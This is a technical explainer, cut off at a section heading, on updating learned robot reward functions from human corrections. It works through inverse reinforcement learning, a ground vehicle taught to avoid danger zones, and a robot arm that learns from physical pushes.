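# Updating a learned robot reward function from human corrections when new hazards appear

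## Reward functions, new hazards and human corrections

A reward function is a rule that scores states, or whole paths through them. The robot's planner or policy picks actions to make that score as high as possible. Engineers can write the rule by hand, but few people can state in advance everything they want from a robot, so many systems learn the rule from human behaviour before the robot goes into use. The robot will then encounter things that were not in its training data. Some of these are new hazards, which are sources of harm that the learned reward does not penalize appropriately. A person nearby can often foresee the harm and will push the robot's arm aside, take the controls or call out a warning. A correction is any such input by which a person objects to what the robot is doing, and it can serve as data for changing the reward while the robot is still at work.

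### Weighted sums and neural networks

Much of the research on corrections uses a reward simple enough to compute by hand. The designer lists features, which are measurable properties of a state, and gives each one a weight. Adding up a feature's values along a path gives its feature count, and the reward of the path is the weighted sum of the counts:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \Phi_i(\xi), \qquad \Phi_i(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} \phi_i(s)$$

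Here ξ is the path, φ_i(s) is the value of feature i in state s, Φ_i(ξ) is its count along the path, and θ_i is its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a household scene common in the literature, in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The four features are the distance to the laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup is.

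Suppose the reward depends on only two features, path length with weight −1 and passing over the laptop with weight −3. The direct path has length 3 and crosses the laptop once, so it scores −6. A detour of length 4 scores −4, so the robot takes the detour. If the laptop weight were zero, the scores would be −3 and −4, and the robot would take the direct path, carrying the coffee over the laptop.

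A neural network can also map raw sensor data directly to a score, without a list of features. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes one such network, ReWiND, which uses video of the robot and a written instruction to estimate how far the task has progressed at each frame. Its training data includes demonstration videos played forward and then partly backward, so that a robot reaching for a cup appears to drop it. The network learns to give such footage falling scores. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with this reward improved policies by a factor of five.

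Corrections affect weighted-sum and neural-network reward functions differently. In a weighted sum, the penalty for passing over a laptop is a single weight, which a correction can change without altering the others. In a network, the same penalty depends on many parameters, so an adjustment that lowers the score of one scene may also change the scores of others. Some systems combine the two, using a network to compute a feature and a weight to set how much it counts.

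### What demonstrations leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way of obtaining a reward from behaviour. It is typically done offline, using a fixed set of data before the robot goes into use. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that these data record states, actions and next states but not rewards, which the learner has to infer. The learner usually proposes reward weights under which the demonstrated paths score well, computes how a robot would behave if it maximised that reward, and repeats both steps until the robot's behaviour resembles the demonstrator's.

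Many reward functions can make the same demonstrations optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which every weight is zero, so all behaviour scores the same and is equally optimal. Practical methods therefore add a criterion for choosing among the candidates, such as the maximum-entropy rule, which selects the explanation that assumes the least beyond the data.

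No such criterion can supply information about a hazard that was absent. If the table in the demonstrations had no laptop on it, the laptop count is zero on every path, and the direct path beats the detour by −3 to −4 whether the laptop weight is −3, 0 or +50. The weight stays wherever the learner's starting assumption put it. A theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general version. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to two sorts of change: credits and debits that cancel out along a path, and arbitrary changes on states that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching. An arm above a laptop that nobody had yet put on the table is such a state. (A demonstrator who steers round a laptop that is present does give evidence about it, since the direct path was available and went unused.)

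The gap can stay hidden while the surroundings stay the same. Gammelli and colleagues show that if a policy's expected feature counts are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its performance is within ε of the expert's under every weight vector of length at most one, even if the recovered weights are wrong. The proof compares the two policies in one environment. A robot with a meaningless laptop weight can therefore pass every test in the training kitchen, and the error begins to matter when a laptop appears.

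Having the hazard present during demonstrations is not enough either. A demonstrator who is busy keeping the cup level may pass the laptop at varying distances, and the learner cannot determine whether this person was indifferent to the laptop or just occupied. Merker and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would help. Twelve people guided a real robot arm after hearing all four goals of the task. When the robot asked for further demonstrations without explanation, the learned reward got slightly worse, by 0.018 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. When it first named the feature it was unsure about, the reward improved by 0.021. These effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature. The learner also gave the explained demonstrations a special weighting, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

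### Three ways a new hazard defeats a learned reward

The coffee robot can fail with the laptop in three places, and they need different repairs.

In the mildest case, the robot already measures the right feature, its distance to the laptop, but training left that feature's weight at or near zero. Changing the weight fully fixes the problem.

The robot may instead have no feature that involves the laptop. Its camera locates the laptop correctly, but its reward depends only on path length, cup angle and height above the table. Two paths with the same values for all three features get the same score whatever the weights, even if one crosses the keyboard. A learner limited to these features will attribute a push to one of them, and may infer that the person wants the cup carried lower. Some systems test for a missing feature by checking how well any known feature explains the push.

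A robot may also have only part of the feature it needs. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) set up a task in which the arm should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. An earlier feature-learning network received the objects' positions but not their attributes, so it could not distinguish open cups from closed ones and learned the same aversion for both. Two graph-based networks that did receive the attributes had close to zero error on the closed cup.

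Lastly, the robot's perception system may fail to detect the laptop, perhaps because it is closed and dark on a dark table. Even if the feature and its weight are both correct, the robot then computes a laptop count of zero, so increasing the weight has no effect. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat recognising an object and selecting a feasible action as separate requirements. They use the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup to show why such failures are difficult to diagnose. The position estimate may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable or the movement may come too late, and only evidence from the individual components can identify the cause.

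The same difficulty applies to corrections. All three failures look the same to the person, who sees the arm heading for the laptop and pushes it away. A method that assumes the first failure will treat every push as evidence about the weights, even when no weights could explain it.

### Corrections as evidence

Conventional robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm yields to a person's push and then returns to its planned path, as if attached to it by a spring. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that this response discards information. In their example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table and a person pushes it down. The robot's planned path was the best one according to its reward function, so if the push was deliberate, the reward function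 was wrong. If the robot returns to its old path, the person will have to keep pushing it down until the task is over.

Turning this argument into a calculation takes a model of how people choose. The standard one is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which people pick better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

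$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c')))}$$

C is the set of things the person could have done, c is what they did, and ψ(c) is the corresponding robot path. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. If two options' rewards differ by 2, the person picks the better one 88% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 3.

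The robot can learn from a correction by using the formula in reverse. It multiplies its current belief in each candidate reward by the probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales the results so the beliefs sum to 1. In the example of the two paths over the table, if the robot starts with even odds on a laptop weight of 0 or −3 and β = 1, a person with a weight of 0 would push the arm onto the detour 27% of the time, and a person with a weight of −3 would do so 88% of the time. One push therefore raises the robot's belief in −3 from 50% to 77%, and a second, independent push raises it to 91%.

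Jeon and colleagues showed that very different inputs can be modelled the same way by specifying C, the set of options the person could choose from, and ψ, which maps each option to robot paths. For a demonstration, C contains every path the person could have shown. For a push, C contains every displacement of the arm, and ψ spreads the chosen displacement smoothly along the rest of the path. Switching the robot off is a choice between the path it was going to follow and one on which it stops. The instruction "Do not go over the water" corresponds to all the paths that obey it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme, applying it to demonstrations, comparisons and switching off. The scheme's weakness is that nobody observes C. If C includes pushes from the far side of the arm but the person could not reach that side, the robot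 will wrongly treat the absence of those pushes as a choice.

The model of the person is also open to objection. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person who fit the Boltzmann model perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action, which conflicts with the idea that the model describes human limitations. Most methods also use one fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training language models on human preferences, proposes lowering β wherever bias probably distorts people's judgement. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns that when attention varies among the people who compare options, the standard estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. If the β for laptop distance is near zero, as it is for the busy demonstrator, every laptop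 weight explains the demonstrations about equally well.

Pushes also cannot change one feature at a time. Ngui and colleagues observe that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. They placed a harmless cup beside the laptop and gave several learning models examples of the arm moving away. All the models marked the area around both objects as bad, not just the area around the laptop. When the examples kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned a feature close to the true one. The researchers generated these examples themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would choose to move the arm or the laptop.

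### The correction loop

Methods that learn from corrections during use follow the same cycle. The robot plans the path that scores best under its current reward function and starts to follow it. When the person corrects it, the robot interprets the correction, typically by working out which path the person would have preferred, and changes the reward function so that this path scores better than before. It then replans from its current position, so the rest of the task also benefits from the correction.

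Methods differ most in how they interpret corrections. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) lists several ways earlier work has treated a correction: as a fragment of a demonstration, a preference for the corrected path over the original, or direct evidence about the weights. Bıyık criticises a cruder interpretation, which gives the robot the same penalty for every intervention, because it loses the information in how the person corrected the robot and what they wanted.

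In the cases that follow, an online update changes the reward function or a separate safety constraint while the robot is in use. A safety constraint rules out certain states regardless of their reward. A robot that sees the laptop slide left and adjusts its path has updated its estimate of the world but not its reward, so replanning alone is not reward learning.

### Learning a reward and copying actions

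A robot could also respond to a correction by imitating it. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to map each state to the action the person took there, without learning a reward function. It is widely applicable and works well with takeovers, because the person shows the right action in the states where the robot was going wrong. Its weakness is that small errors accumulate until the robot reaches states that no example covers.

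Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. A learned reward can capture a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, which applies anywhere. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) make a similar case against methods that only bend the current path towards the person's hand. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, a robot that has updated its reward will also move closer to a second table. In the coffee example, if someone later moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the cloned action "move left here" becomes useless or harmful, while a negative weight on passing over laptops still produces a suitable detour.

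Because the robot applies a learned reward function in new situations, misinterpreting a correction can cause errors far from where the person made it. If a person pushes the robot away from a laptop and it infers that it should carry cups lower, it will carry them lower over every table, whereas a badly copied action would cause errors mostly near the spot where the person pushed.

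## A ground vehicle taught to drive around danger zones

A person can push a robot arm away from a laptop, but has to take the controls to keep a vehicle off a buried explosive. *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2019) describes a system that learns from such takeovers, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University. It runs on a Clearpath Husky, a small four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner and cameras. An operator who dislikes how the robot is driving takes over with a joystick, drives a short stretch properly and hands back control. The robot then updates its reward weights in at most 30 seconds of training. The intended users are soldiers and disaster-response teams, who may find a road under mud after a hurricane and cannot wait for engineers to adapt the software. An earlier conference version, *Robot Navigation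 from Human Demonstration* (2018), did not include danger zones or retraining during operation.

### The reward as a stack of maps

The robot divides the ground into grid cells, and each feature is a map that gives every cell a 1 or a 0. The laser scanner supplies the obstacle map. For the road and grass maps, a vision model labels the pixels of each camera image, and the system matches the pixels to grid cells and gives each cell its most common label. Closer views of a cell count for more because the cell fills more pixels in them. People supply the fourth map, "avoidance", as circles around places they believe are dangerous.

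In a map of ones and zeros, a road cell at the verge has the same value as one in the middle of the road, so such maps cannot express "drive on the road, but near the grass". To express this, the system adds blurred copies of each map, in which a cell's value rises as it gets closer to marked cells. The danger-zone work used copies of each of its four maps with blur radii of one, two, three and four cells. A negative weight on grass and a positive weight on blurred grass together put the highest reward along the road's edge. With blurred avoidance maps, the robot can likewise learn from demonstrations how much room to leave around a zone.

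The reward is the weighted sum from the coffee example, with one weight per map. Wigness and colleagues considered neural-network rewards but decided against them because they need many more demonstrations. However, the weighted sum gives a grass cell the same penalty everywhere, so the robot can learn that danger is worse than grass but not that grass is acceptable only beside a danger zone.

### Deriving the learning rule

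The rule for setting the weights comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), who developed it to model the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They require the probability distribution over paths to have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as this requirement allows.

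Write $\tilde{\Phi}_i$ for the average count of feature i over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$ while keeping $\sum_\xi P(\xi)\,\Phi_i(\xi) = \tilde{\Phi}_i$ for every feature and $\sum_\xi P(\xi) = 1$. Give each matching condition a Lagrange multiplier θ_i and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero. Then log P(ξ) equals $\sum_i \theta_i \Phi_i(\xi)$ plus a constant, so

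$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i \theta_i \Phi_i(\xi)\right)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp\left(\sum_i \theta_i \Phi_i(\xi')\right)$$

The multipliers are the reward weights, and the result is the noisily rational model with β = 1 and every possible path as an option. This form is exact when each move has a predictable outcome. When outcomes are unpredictable, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.

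Training then looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The average log-probability of N demonstrations is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \theta_i \tilde{\Phi}_i - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to θ_i is $\tilde{\Phi}_i$. Differentiating log Z gives each path's count multiplied by its probability, summed over all paths, which is the count the model expects. Therefore

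$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \tilde{\Phi}_i - \sum_\xi P(\xi \mid \theta)\,\Phi_i(\xi)$$

or demonstrated count minus expected count. If the current weights would take the robot through more danger cells than the operator crossed, the difference is negative and the avoidance weight falls. When the two counts agree, the weight stops moving. With predictable moves, L has no false peaks, so a poor starting point costs time but does not trap the learner.

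A map has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two sweeps. The backward sweep computes a total for each cell, covering all the paths that lead on from it, from its neighbours' totals. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each move. The forward sweep puts all the probability on the starting cell and passes it along according to those move probabilities, one time step after another. Adding up the probability that each cell receives gives its expected number of visits, and multiplying visits by feature values gives the expected counts. The learner repeats both sweeps at every training step. This is manageable for a few streets, but *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026), whose maps cover about 1,244 square kilometres, uses a method with no planner inside the training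 loop.

If a hazard appears on none of the training maps, the gradient for its weight is zero, so training never changes that weight, as with the absent laptop. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, measured the effect in a simulated village. The operator drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Maximum-entropy training gave asphalt a weight of 0.567 and grass −0.304, but left mud at its starting value of 0, so the robot treated mud as better than grass. In three test scenarios, 31%, 17% and 90% of its path was in mud.

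When the Husky trains from scratch, its weights start at random values between −5 and 5. An avoidance weight that no demonstration has changed keeps its random value, and if that value is positive, the robot will seek out danger zones.

### Retraining while the robot is in use

The joystick has two triggers. Holding the left one overrides the robot, and operators use it to drive to a starting position or to keep the vehicle safe. Holding both marks the drive as a demonstration, which the system records until the operator lets go. Without this distinction, every trip back to the start would enter the training data as an example of good driving. But the robot also learns nothing from an emergency swerve made with the left trigger alone, even though the swerve may be strong evidence of a hazard.

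After a demonstration, training starts from the weights currently in use and runs over all the stored examples together with the new one. It ends when the weights settle or 30 seconds have passed, and the planner then receives the result. The operator can interrupt again if the driving is still wrong. (Many robot-arm methods instead change the weights in a single step after each push.)

Keeping the old examples guards against forgetting, in which a learner trained only on recent data loses what it learned from earlier data. Danger zones make forgetting likely. In one small example, a zone lies across a road. The straight path crosses three danger cells and no grass, while the detour crosses four grass cells and no danger. Earlier training left the grass weight at −0.5, and the avoidance weight is 0. The straight path scores 0 and the detour −2, so the robot drives through the zone.

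Under the model, the straight path has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, so the expected number of danger cells is 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. The operator now takes over twice and drives the detour both times. The demonstrated danger count is 0, so the gradient for the avoidance weight is −2.64. Each detour also crosses four grass cells, compared with an expected 0.48, so the gradient for grass is +3.52. The two detours are evidence both that the operator avoids danger and that the operator prefers grass, and they can't distinguish between these explanations.

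Suppose the robot also has four older demonstrations from a road without danger zones. In each one, the operator could have cut across four grass cells but stayed on the road. These demonstrations pull the grass weight back down. The table compares training on the two detours alone with training on all six examples. Each training step moves each weight by 0.2 times its average gradient.

| Training | Avoidance weight | Grass weight | Score through the zone | Score of the detour | On a road with no zone |
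|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detours | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −2.00 | Stays on the road |
| One step, two detours only | −0.53 | +0.20 | −1.59 | +0.82 | Leaves it for the grass |
| Three steps, all six examples | −0.42 | −0.26 | −1.25 | −1.04 | Stays on the road |

Both versions go round the zone, but the robot that trained only on the detours has forgotten to stay off the grass.

The protection slows learning as examples accumulate. The older examples contain no danger zones, so they do not counteract the change to the avoidance weight, but averaging over them makes each step smaller. Each step also takes longer because the learner computes expected counts for every stored example. With a fixed limit of 30 seconds, a robot with hundreds of demonstrations might stop well short of the weights it needs. The field trial tested this procedure with at most six demonstrations.

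The example also shows how little protection a penalty can give. If the detour needed five grass cells instead of four, it would score −1.29, and the robot would go back to driving through the zone, which scores −1.25. Longer training would raise that threshold but could not remove it, because with any finite penalty the robot would still cross the zone if the detour scored low enough. For explosives, a safety constraint that rules out entering those cells would be the more natural choice.

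### Trials with mapped danger zones

Wigness and colleagues first tested danger zones with offline training, at a military training site built to resemble a village. They marked circular zones with radii of 2 to 3 metres, which covered large parts of the road, including its edges. An operator gave 12 demonstrations of following the road's edge and leaving it only to get round a zone. Teaching the robot only to follow the road's edge had taken six demonstrations, and teaching it a "covert" behaviour, staying close to buildings, had taken four. The researchers found that more examples helped here because the robot had to reconcile two aims.

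In each trial, a person first drove the route to provide a reference path. The robot then drove between the same two points using the learned reward and using a baseline planner that accounted for obstacles but not for terrain or danger zones. Because the person drove first, the robot already had a map of the terrain, which it would lack in a new area.

The score was the modified Hausdorff distance. For each point on the robot's path A, it takes the distance to the nearest point on the human path B, and then averages:

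$$h(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} d(a,b)$$

A lower value means a closer match. The table gives the results in metres.

| Route | Learned reward, mean | Baseline, mean | Learned reward, best run | Baseline, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q–U | 1.682 | 1.703 | 1.381 | 1.320 |
| B–V | 0.775 | 1.047 | 0.720 | 0.904 |
| C–V | 1.100 | 1.263 | 0.677 | 1.127 |

The learned reward has the lower mean on all three routes, though the difference on Q–U is only 2 centimetres. Wigness and colleagues state that it also does better on every route when comparing best runs, but their figures for Q–U show the baseline ahead. The standard protocol called for four trials per route, and B–V had only two, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

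The larger problem is that this distance is a very poor indicator of whether the robot entered a danger zone. For example, a 100-metre route might have one zone of 2 metres radius in the middle. The person drives round its upper edge in a half circle, and the robot follows the same path except that it goes straight through the centre. For the 4 metres inside the zone, the robot is on average 1 metre from the human path, which adds only 0.04 metres to the score when averaged over the whole route. A second robot goes safely round the lower edge. It is further from the human path for longer, so its score is about 0.09. Because a lower score counts as better, this measure ranks the robot that drove over the explosive above the one that avoided it.

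Something similar happened on one field run between C and V. The person and the robot drove in opposite directions and passed one of the zones on different sides. This lowered the robot's score, even though both avoided the zone.

The measure works better when a behaviour changes the whole path. For covert driving, the robot's path averaged 1.415 metres from the human path with the learned reward and 5.201 metres with the baseline, a gap too wide to come from a few metres of detour. With the road-edge reward, the robot's path was closer to the human path than the baseline's on eight of nine routes in the village. On the ninth, the road was narrower and had less grass beside it, and the robot strayed off the road. These results are good evidence that a handful of demonstrations can teach terrain preferences that also apply in places other than where the operator gave the demonstrations.

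The plotted paths are the best evidence on danger zones. On the C–V run, the baseline drove into a zone with a radius of 2.5 metres, while the robot with the learned reward went around all five zones on the route. On a run between Q and U, the robot with the learned reward again stayed out of the zones. Wigness and colleagues do not report how many zones each planner entered over all the runs. They also do not present the comparison as a contest, since a planner that has no information about the zones will drive through them. The same learned planner without the danger-zone demonstrations would have been a more informative baseline.

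### The online trial

The field retraining trial comes closer to that comparison because it shows the same robot before and after it learned about danger. The robot began with random weights and no demonstrations. After the operator gave three examples of driving along the road's edge, the robot retrained itself but drove onto the grass. After a fourth example, it followed the road's edge as intended.

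The researchers then added danger zones to the map, and the robot planned a path through one. The operator took over and gave two demonstrations of driving around the zones. After the robot retrained on all six examples, its next two planned paths avoided the zones.

The whole method depends on this sequence, which worked with very little human effort. The evidence is a set of example runs, shown as pictures of the robot's map. Wigness and colleagues call them an initial set of experiments and give no distances, number of repetitions or failure rate. The pictures after the last update show planned paths, so they provide little evidence of how closely the vehicle would have followed them. They also don't show whether the robot still drove well on roads without danger zones, which is where the small example above went wrong.

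### Where the danger map comes from

In both trials, people gave the robot a map of the areas to avoid, based on prior intelligence, and the demonstrations only taught it how much weight to give that map. As in the coffee robot example, this is like people adding the missing feature by hand, which leaves the robot with only a wrong weight, the mildest of the three failures. An explosive missing from the map is like the laptop that the camera failed to detect, and the robot will drive over it however negative the avoidance weight is.

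The map also has to be accurate. The robot's satellite positioning was at times off by 2 or 3 metres, which is as large as the danger zones themselves, and the researchers switched to a surveying instrument to record the paths in the danger-zone trials. If the avoidance circle were misplaced by that much on the robot's map, the robot could drive around safe ground and into the real danger.

The same laboratory later enabled a robot to detect one kind of danger for itself. In *Using perception cues for context-aware navigation in dynamic outdoor environments*, Wigness, Rogers and colleagues (2021) stored two sets of reward weights on a Husky robot, one for driving along the road's edge and one for covert driving. A separate network handled driving among pedestrians. When the robot's camera detected a rifle, the robot switched to the covert weights and kept them until it reached its goal. It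 completed 11 of 12 trials, over distances of 50 to 100 metres. It first detected the rifle from between 0.5 and 9.9 metres away. To limit false alarms, the robot switched only after detecting a rifle in three consecutive frames. Only one false alarm changed its behaviour.

The robot could find the hazard because the team had prepared for it in advance. The detector's training data included about 15,000 labelled examples of rifles, from a labelling effort that took several months, and about 100,000 synthetic images. Even so, the version trained on hand-labelled images scored 78.7% in average precision on clear views and 33.2% when something partly hid the rifle. The robot also learned nothing during the trials, since it only switched between weights it already had. The 2019 system can handle a new hazard within minutes if someone draws it on the map, whereas the 2021 system needs no map but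 can respond only to the hazard its designers chose.

In the 2021 trials, the robot projected terrain labels onto its map only 5 metres ahead, so at the start of a run most of the route to the goal crossed unknown ground, and the planned path resembled the demonstrated behaviour less closely. In the earlier trials, a person had driven the route first, which avoided this problem.

Ellis and colleagues tried to make the robot cautious about terrain that its demonstrations did not cover. They considered 64 combinations of weights for grass, mud and asphalt, and computed how probable each was given the demonstrations. If a terrain's weight remained uncertain enough, the robot assumed the worst allowed value. Otherwise, it used the average. With no prior information about the terrains, the share of the path in mud fell from 31% to 21% in the first scenario, from 17% to zero in the second, and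 from 90% to zero in the third. With an informative prior, the share in the first scenario fell further, to 6%. The safer route could be much longer. In the second scenario, the average path length rose from 267 to more than 430.

The published settings complicate this explanation. The threshold for assuming the worst was an uncertainty of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mud's uncertainty was 0.981 without prior information and 0.797 with the informative prior, so the worst-case rule never applied to it. Its negative weight was instead an average over allowed values from −2 to 1. The midpoint of that range is −0.5, so part of the negative weight credited to caution came from the designers' choice of range. The robot also had to recognise mud, which was easy because the simulator supplied correct terrain labels for its camera images. However, unlike the danger-zone trials, the study directly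 measured time spent in the hazard.

More recent work teaches terrain preferences faster but does not solve the problem of unmapped danger. Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Autonomy*, used about five minutes of human driving in a simulator to train a network that picks one of 21 steering paths. During training, the driver chose only between terrains next to each other in a ranking of mud, rock, water and impassable ground, but in testing the vehicle also chose sensibly among combinations it had not encountered. The simulator labelled all four terrain types, and the vehicle could not learn from corrections while driving. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) avoids retraining by using a network that turns an image and a few stated preferences between terrains into a cost map.

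Viswanath and colleagues trained their method on 1,130 kilometres of recorded driving, combined with satellite images and aerial laser scans. It treats ground where someone has driven as passable, and other ground as unknown rather than deadly. On seven routes at two sites, it reduced operator interventions by about 85% compared with a robot that planned only from its immediate surroundings. Counting interventions is more practical than measuring closeness to a human path, because an operator generally steps in when something is going wrong. However, the method would not reveal a new danger on a familiar track, because it would still treat past driving there as evidence that the ground was safe.

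## A robot arm pushed away from an object

The Husky retrained only after an operator had finished a demonstration. A person who sees a robot arm carrying coffee toward a laptop has time to do little more than push the arm away. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues presented a method that updates the reward weights during the push, so that the arm changes the rest of that movement. Losey and colleagues developed the method further in 2021. Both versions assume that the robot already measures the right features, such as its distance from the laptop, and that only the weights are wrong.

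### From a push to new weights

Impedance control holds the arm near its planned path with a spring-like force. A push acts on one point of the path for a moment, so it does not show what the person wants for the rest. The method fills in the rest by bending the planned path:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

ξ_r is the planned path, and ξ_h is the robot's guess at the path the person wants. U_h lists the person's force at each time step and is zero except at the current one. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. For example, on a path with three waypoints between fixed ends, the matrix that Losey and colleagues used turns a push that moves the middle waypoint by 10 centimetres into a shift of 5 centimetres for each of its neighbours. The 2017 version used a different matrix, which spreads the same push in a smoother curve.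 Both shapes are guesses, and everything the robot learns from the push depends on which shape is used.

The robot then counts the features along both paths and moves the weights in the direction of the difference:

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \theta^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

A feature's weight rises if the bent path contains more of that feature than the planned path, and falls if it contains less. The step size α sets how much the weight changes.

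Where the Husky's rule used the counts expected over all possible paths, this one uses the counts of the single planned path. Losey and colleagues justify the shortcut with the noisily rational model, adding a penalty for effort so that people favour paths close to the planned one. The model's denominator covers every path the person might have wanted, and no robot could compute it during a push. They approximate it using the score of the planned path. The logarithm of the probability is then just the difference between the two paths' scores, plus a term that does not involve the weights. They also assume that the true weights follow a bell curve around the starting weights θ⁰ with variance α. The most probable weights after several pushes are those that maximise

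$$\sum_t \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^0 \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The step size therefore represents how unsure the designer was about the starting weights.

The approximation always moves the weights by the same amount for the same difference in counts, even when the weights already explain the push. The full model would learn little from such a push, but with the approximation, learning stops only when the person stops pushing. This mattered little in a small simulation with one unknown weight. The robot's regret, which is the reward it lost relative to the ideal path, was 0.62 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.55 for a much slower method that tracked the probability of each candidate weight.

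The arm replans after each update, and this cycle repeats at every time step while the person is pushing, so one push can produce many updates. The planner recomputes the whole path from start to goal, not just the part ahead of the arm. If the new path always began where the person had pushed the arm, the spring force would vanish, and the person could not feel whether the robot's planned path still went somewhere else.

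### A worked example

Suppose the features are path length and closeness to the laptop, with weights of −1 and 0. The planned path has feature counts of 10 and 4. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the corrected path has counts of 12 and 1. Multiplying the differences, +2 and −3, by a step size of 0.2 raises the length weight by 0.4 and lowers the laptop weight by 0.6, so both end at −0.6. The planned path now scores −8.4 and the corrected path −7.8, so the arm takes the corrected path.

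The person was objecting to the laptop, but the push also weakened the robot's penalty on path length. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is hard to avoid here because going round an object almost always makes the path longer. A second identical push would bring the length weight to −0.2 and a third to +0.2, after which the reward would increase with path length. Losey and colleagues kept the length weight fixed in their simulations, which prevents this error but not unintended learning about other features.

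They also tested a more cautious rule that updates only the feature whose count changed most. In the example, that feature is closeness to the laptop, so the weights become −1 and −0.6. The length weight is unchanged, but the planned path still scores 0.2 higher, so the person has to push again.

| Weights | Length | Laptop | Planned path scores | Corrected path scores | Arm takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
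| Before the push | −1.0 | 0 | −10.0 | −12.0 | Planned path |
| Full update, one push | −0.6 | −0.6 | −8.4 | −7.8 | Corrected path |
| One feature, one push | −1.0 | −0.6 | −12.4 | −12.6 | Planned path |
| One feature, two pushes | −1.0 | −1.2 | −14.8 | −13.2 | Corrected path |

Which feature "changed most" depends on the units. If the designer had measured length in units half as large, its count would have changed by 4 and the robot would have updated the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues therefore scale all features to be equally sensitive. The rule can still pick the wrong feature after a wide detour. If the person pushed the arm so far that the counts became 15 and 1, length would have changed by 5 and closeness by 3. The length weight would go from −1 to 0 and the laptop weight would stay at 0, so the robot would rate all paths equally.

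### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a seven-joint robot arm made by Kinova. Ten people from the Berkeley community took part, all with technical backgrounds but no experience of this arm. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup with one weight in its reward function set wrong, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. Participants did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers chose the ground-truth reward, showed each participant the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to push as little as possible.

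People pushed with less force and for less time when the robot learned, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one on the feature that needed correcting. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). On seven-point scales where higher is better, ratings rose from 1.70 to 5.10 for how well the robot understood the person, from 1.25 to 5.10 for how little effort it demanded, and from 1.80 to 4.80 for collaboration. Predictability did not improve significantly. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode", which fairly describes a planner switching to a different best path.

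These results show that the method works on real hardware and saves people effort, at least compared with a robot that cannot learn. A simulation provided a more demanding comparison, with a robot that changed its future path by adopting the bent path but did not learn any weights. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort.

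However, each task in the user study had a single unknown weight, so a push could not teach the robot the wrong thing. Participants also knew in advance what was wrong with the path. The study therefore does not show whether people would notice an unexpected hazard early enough to push.

### Unintended learning

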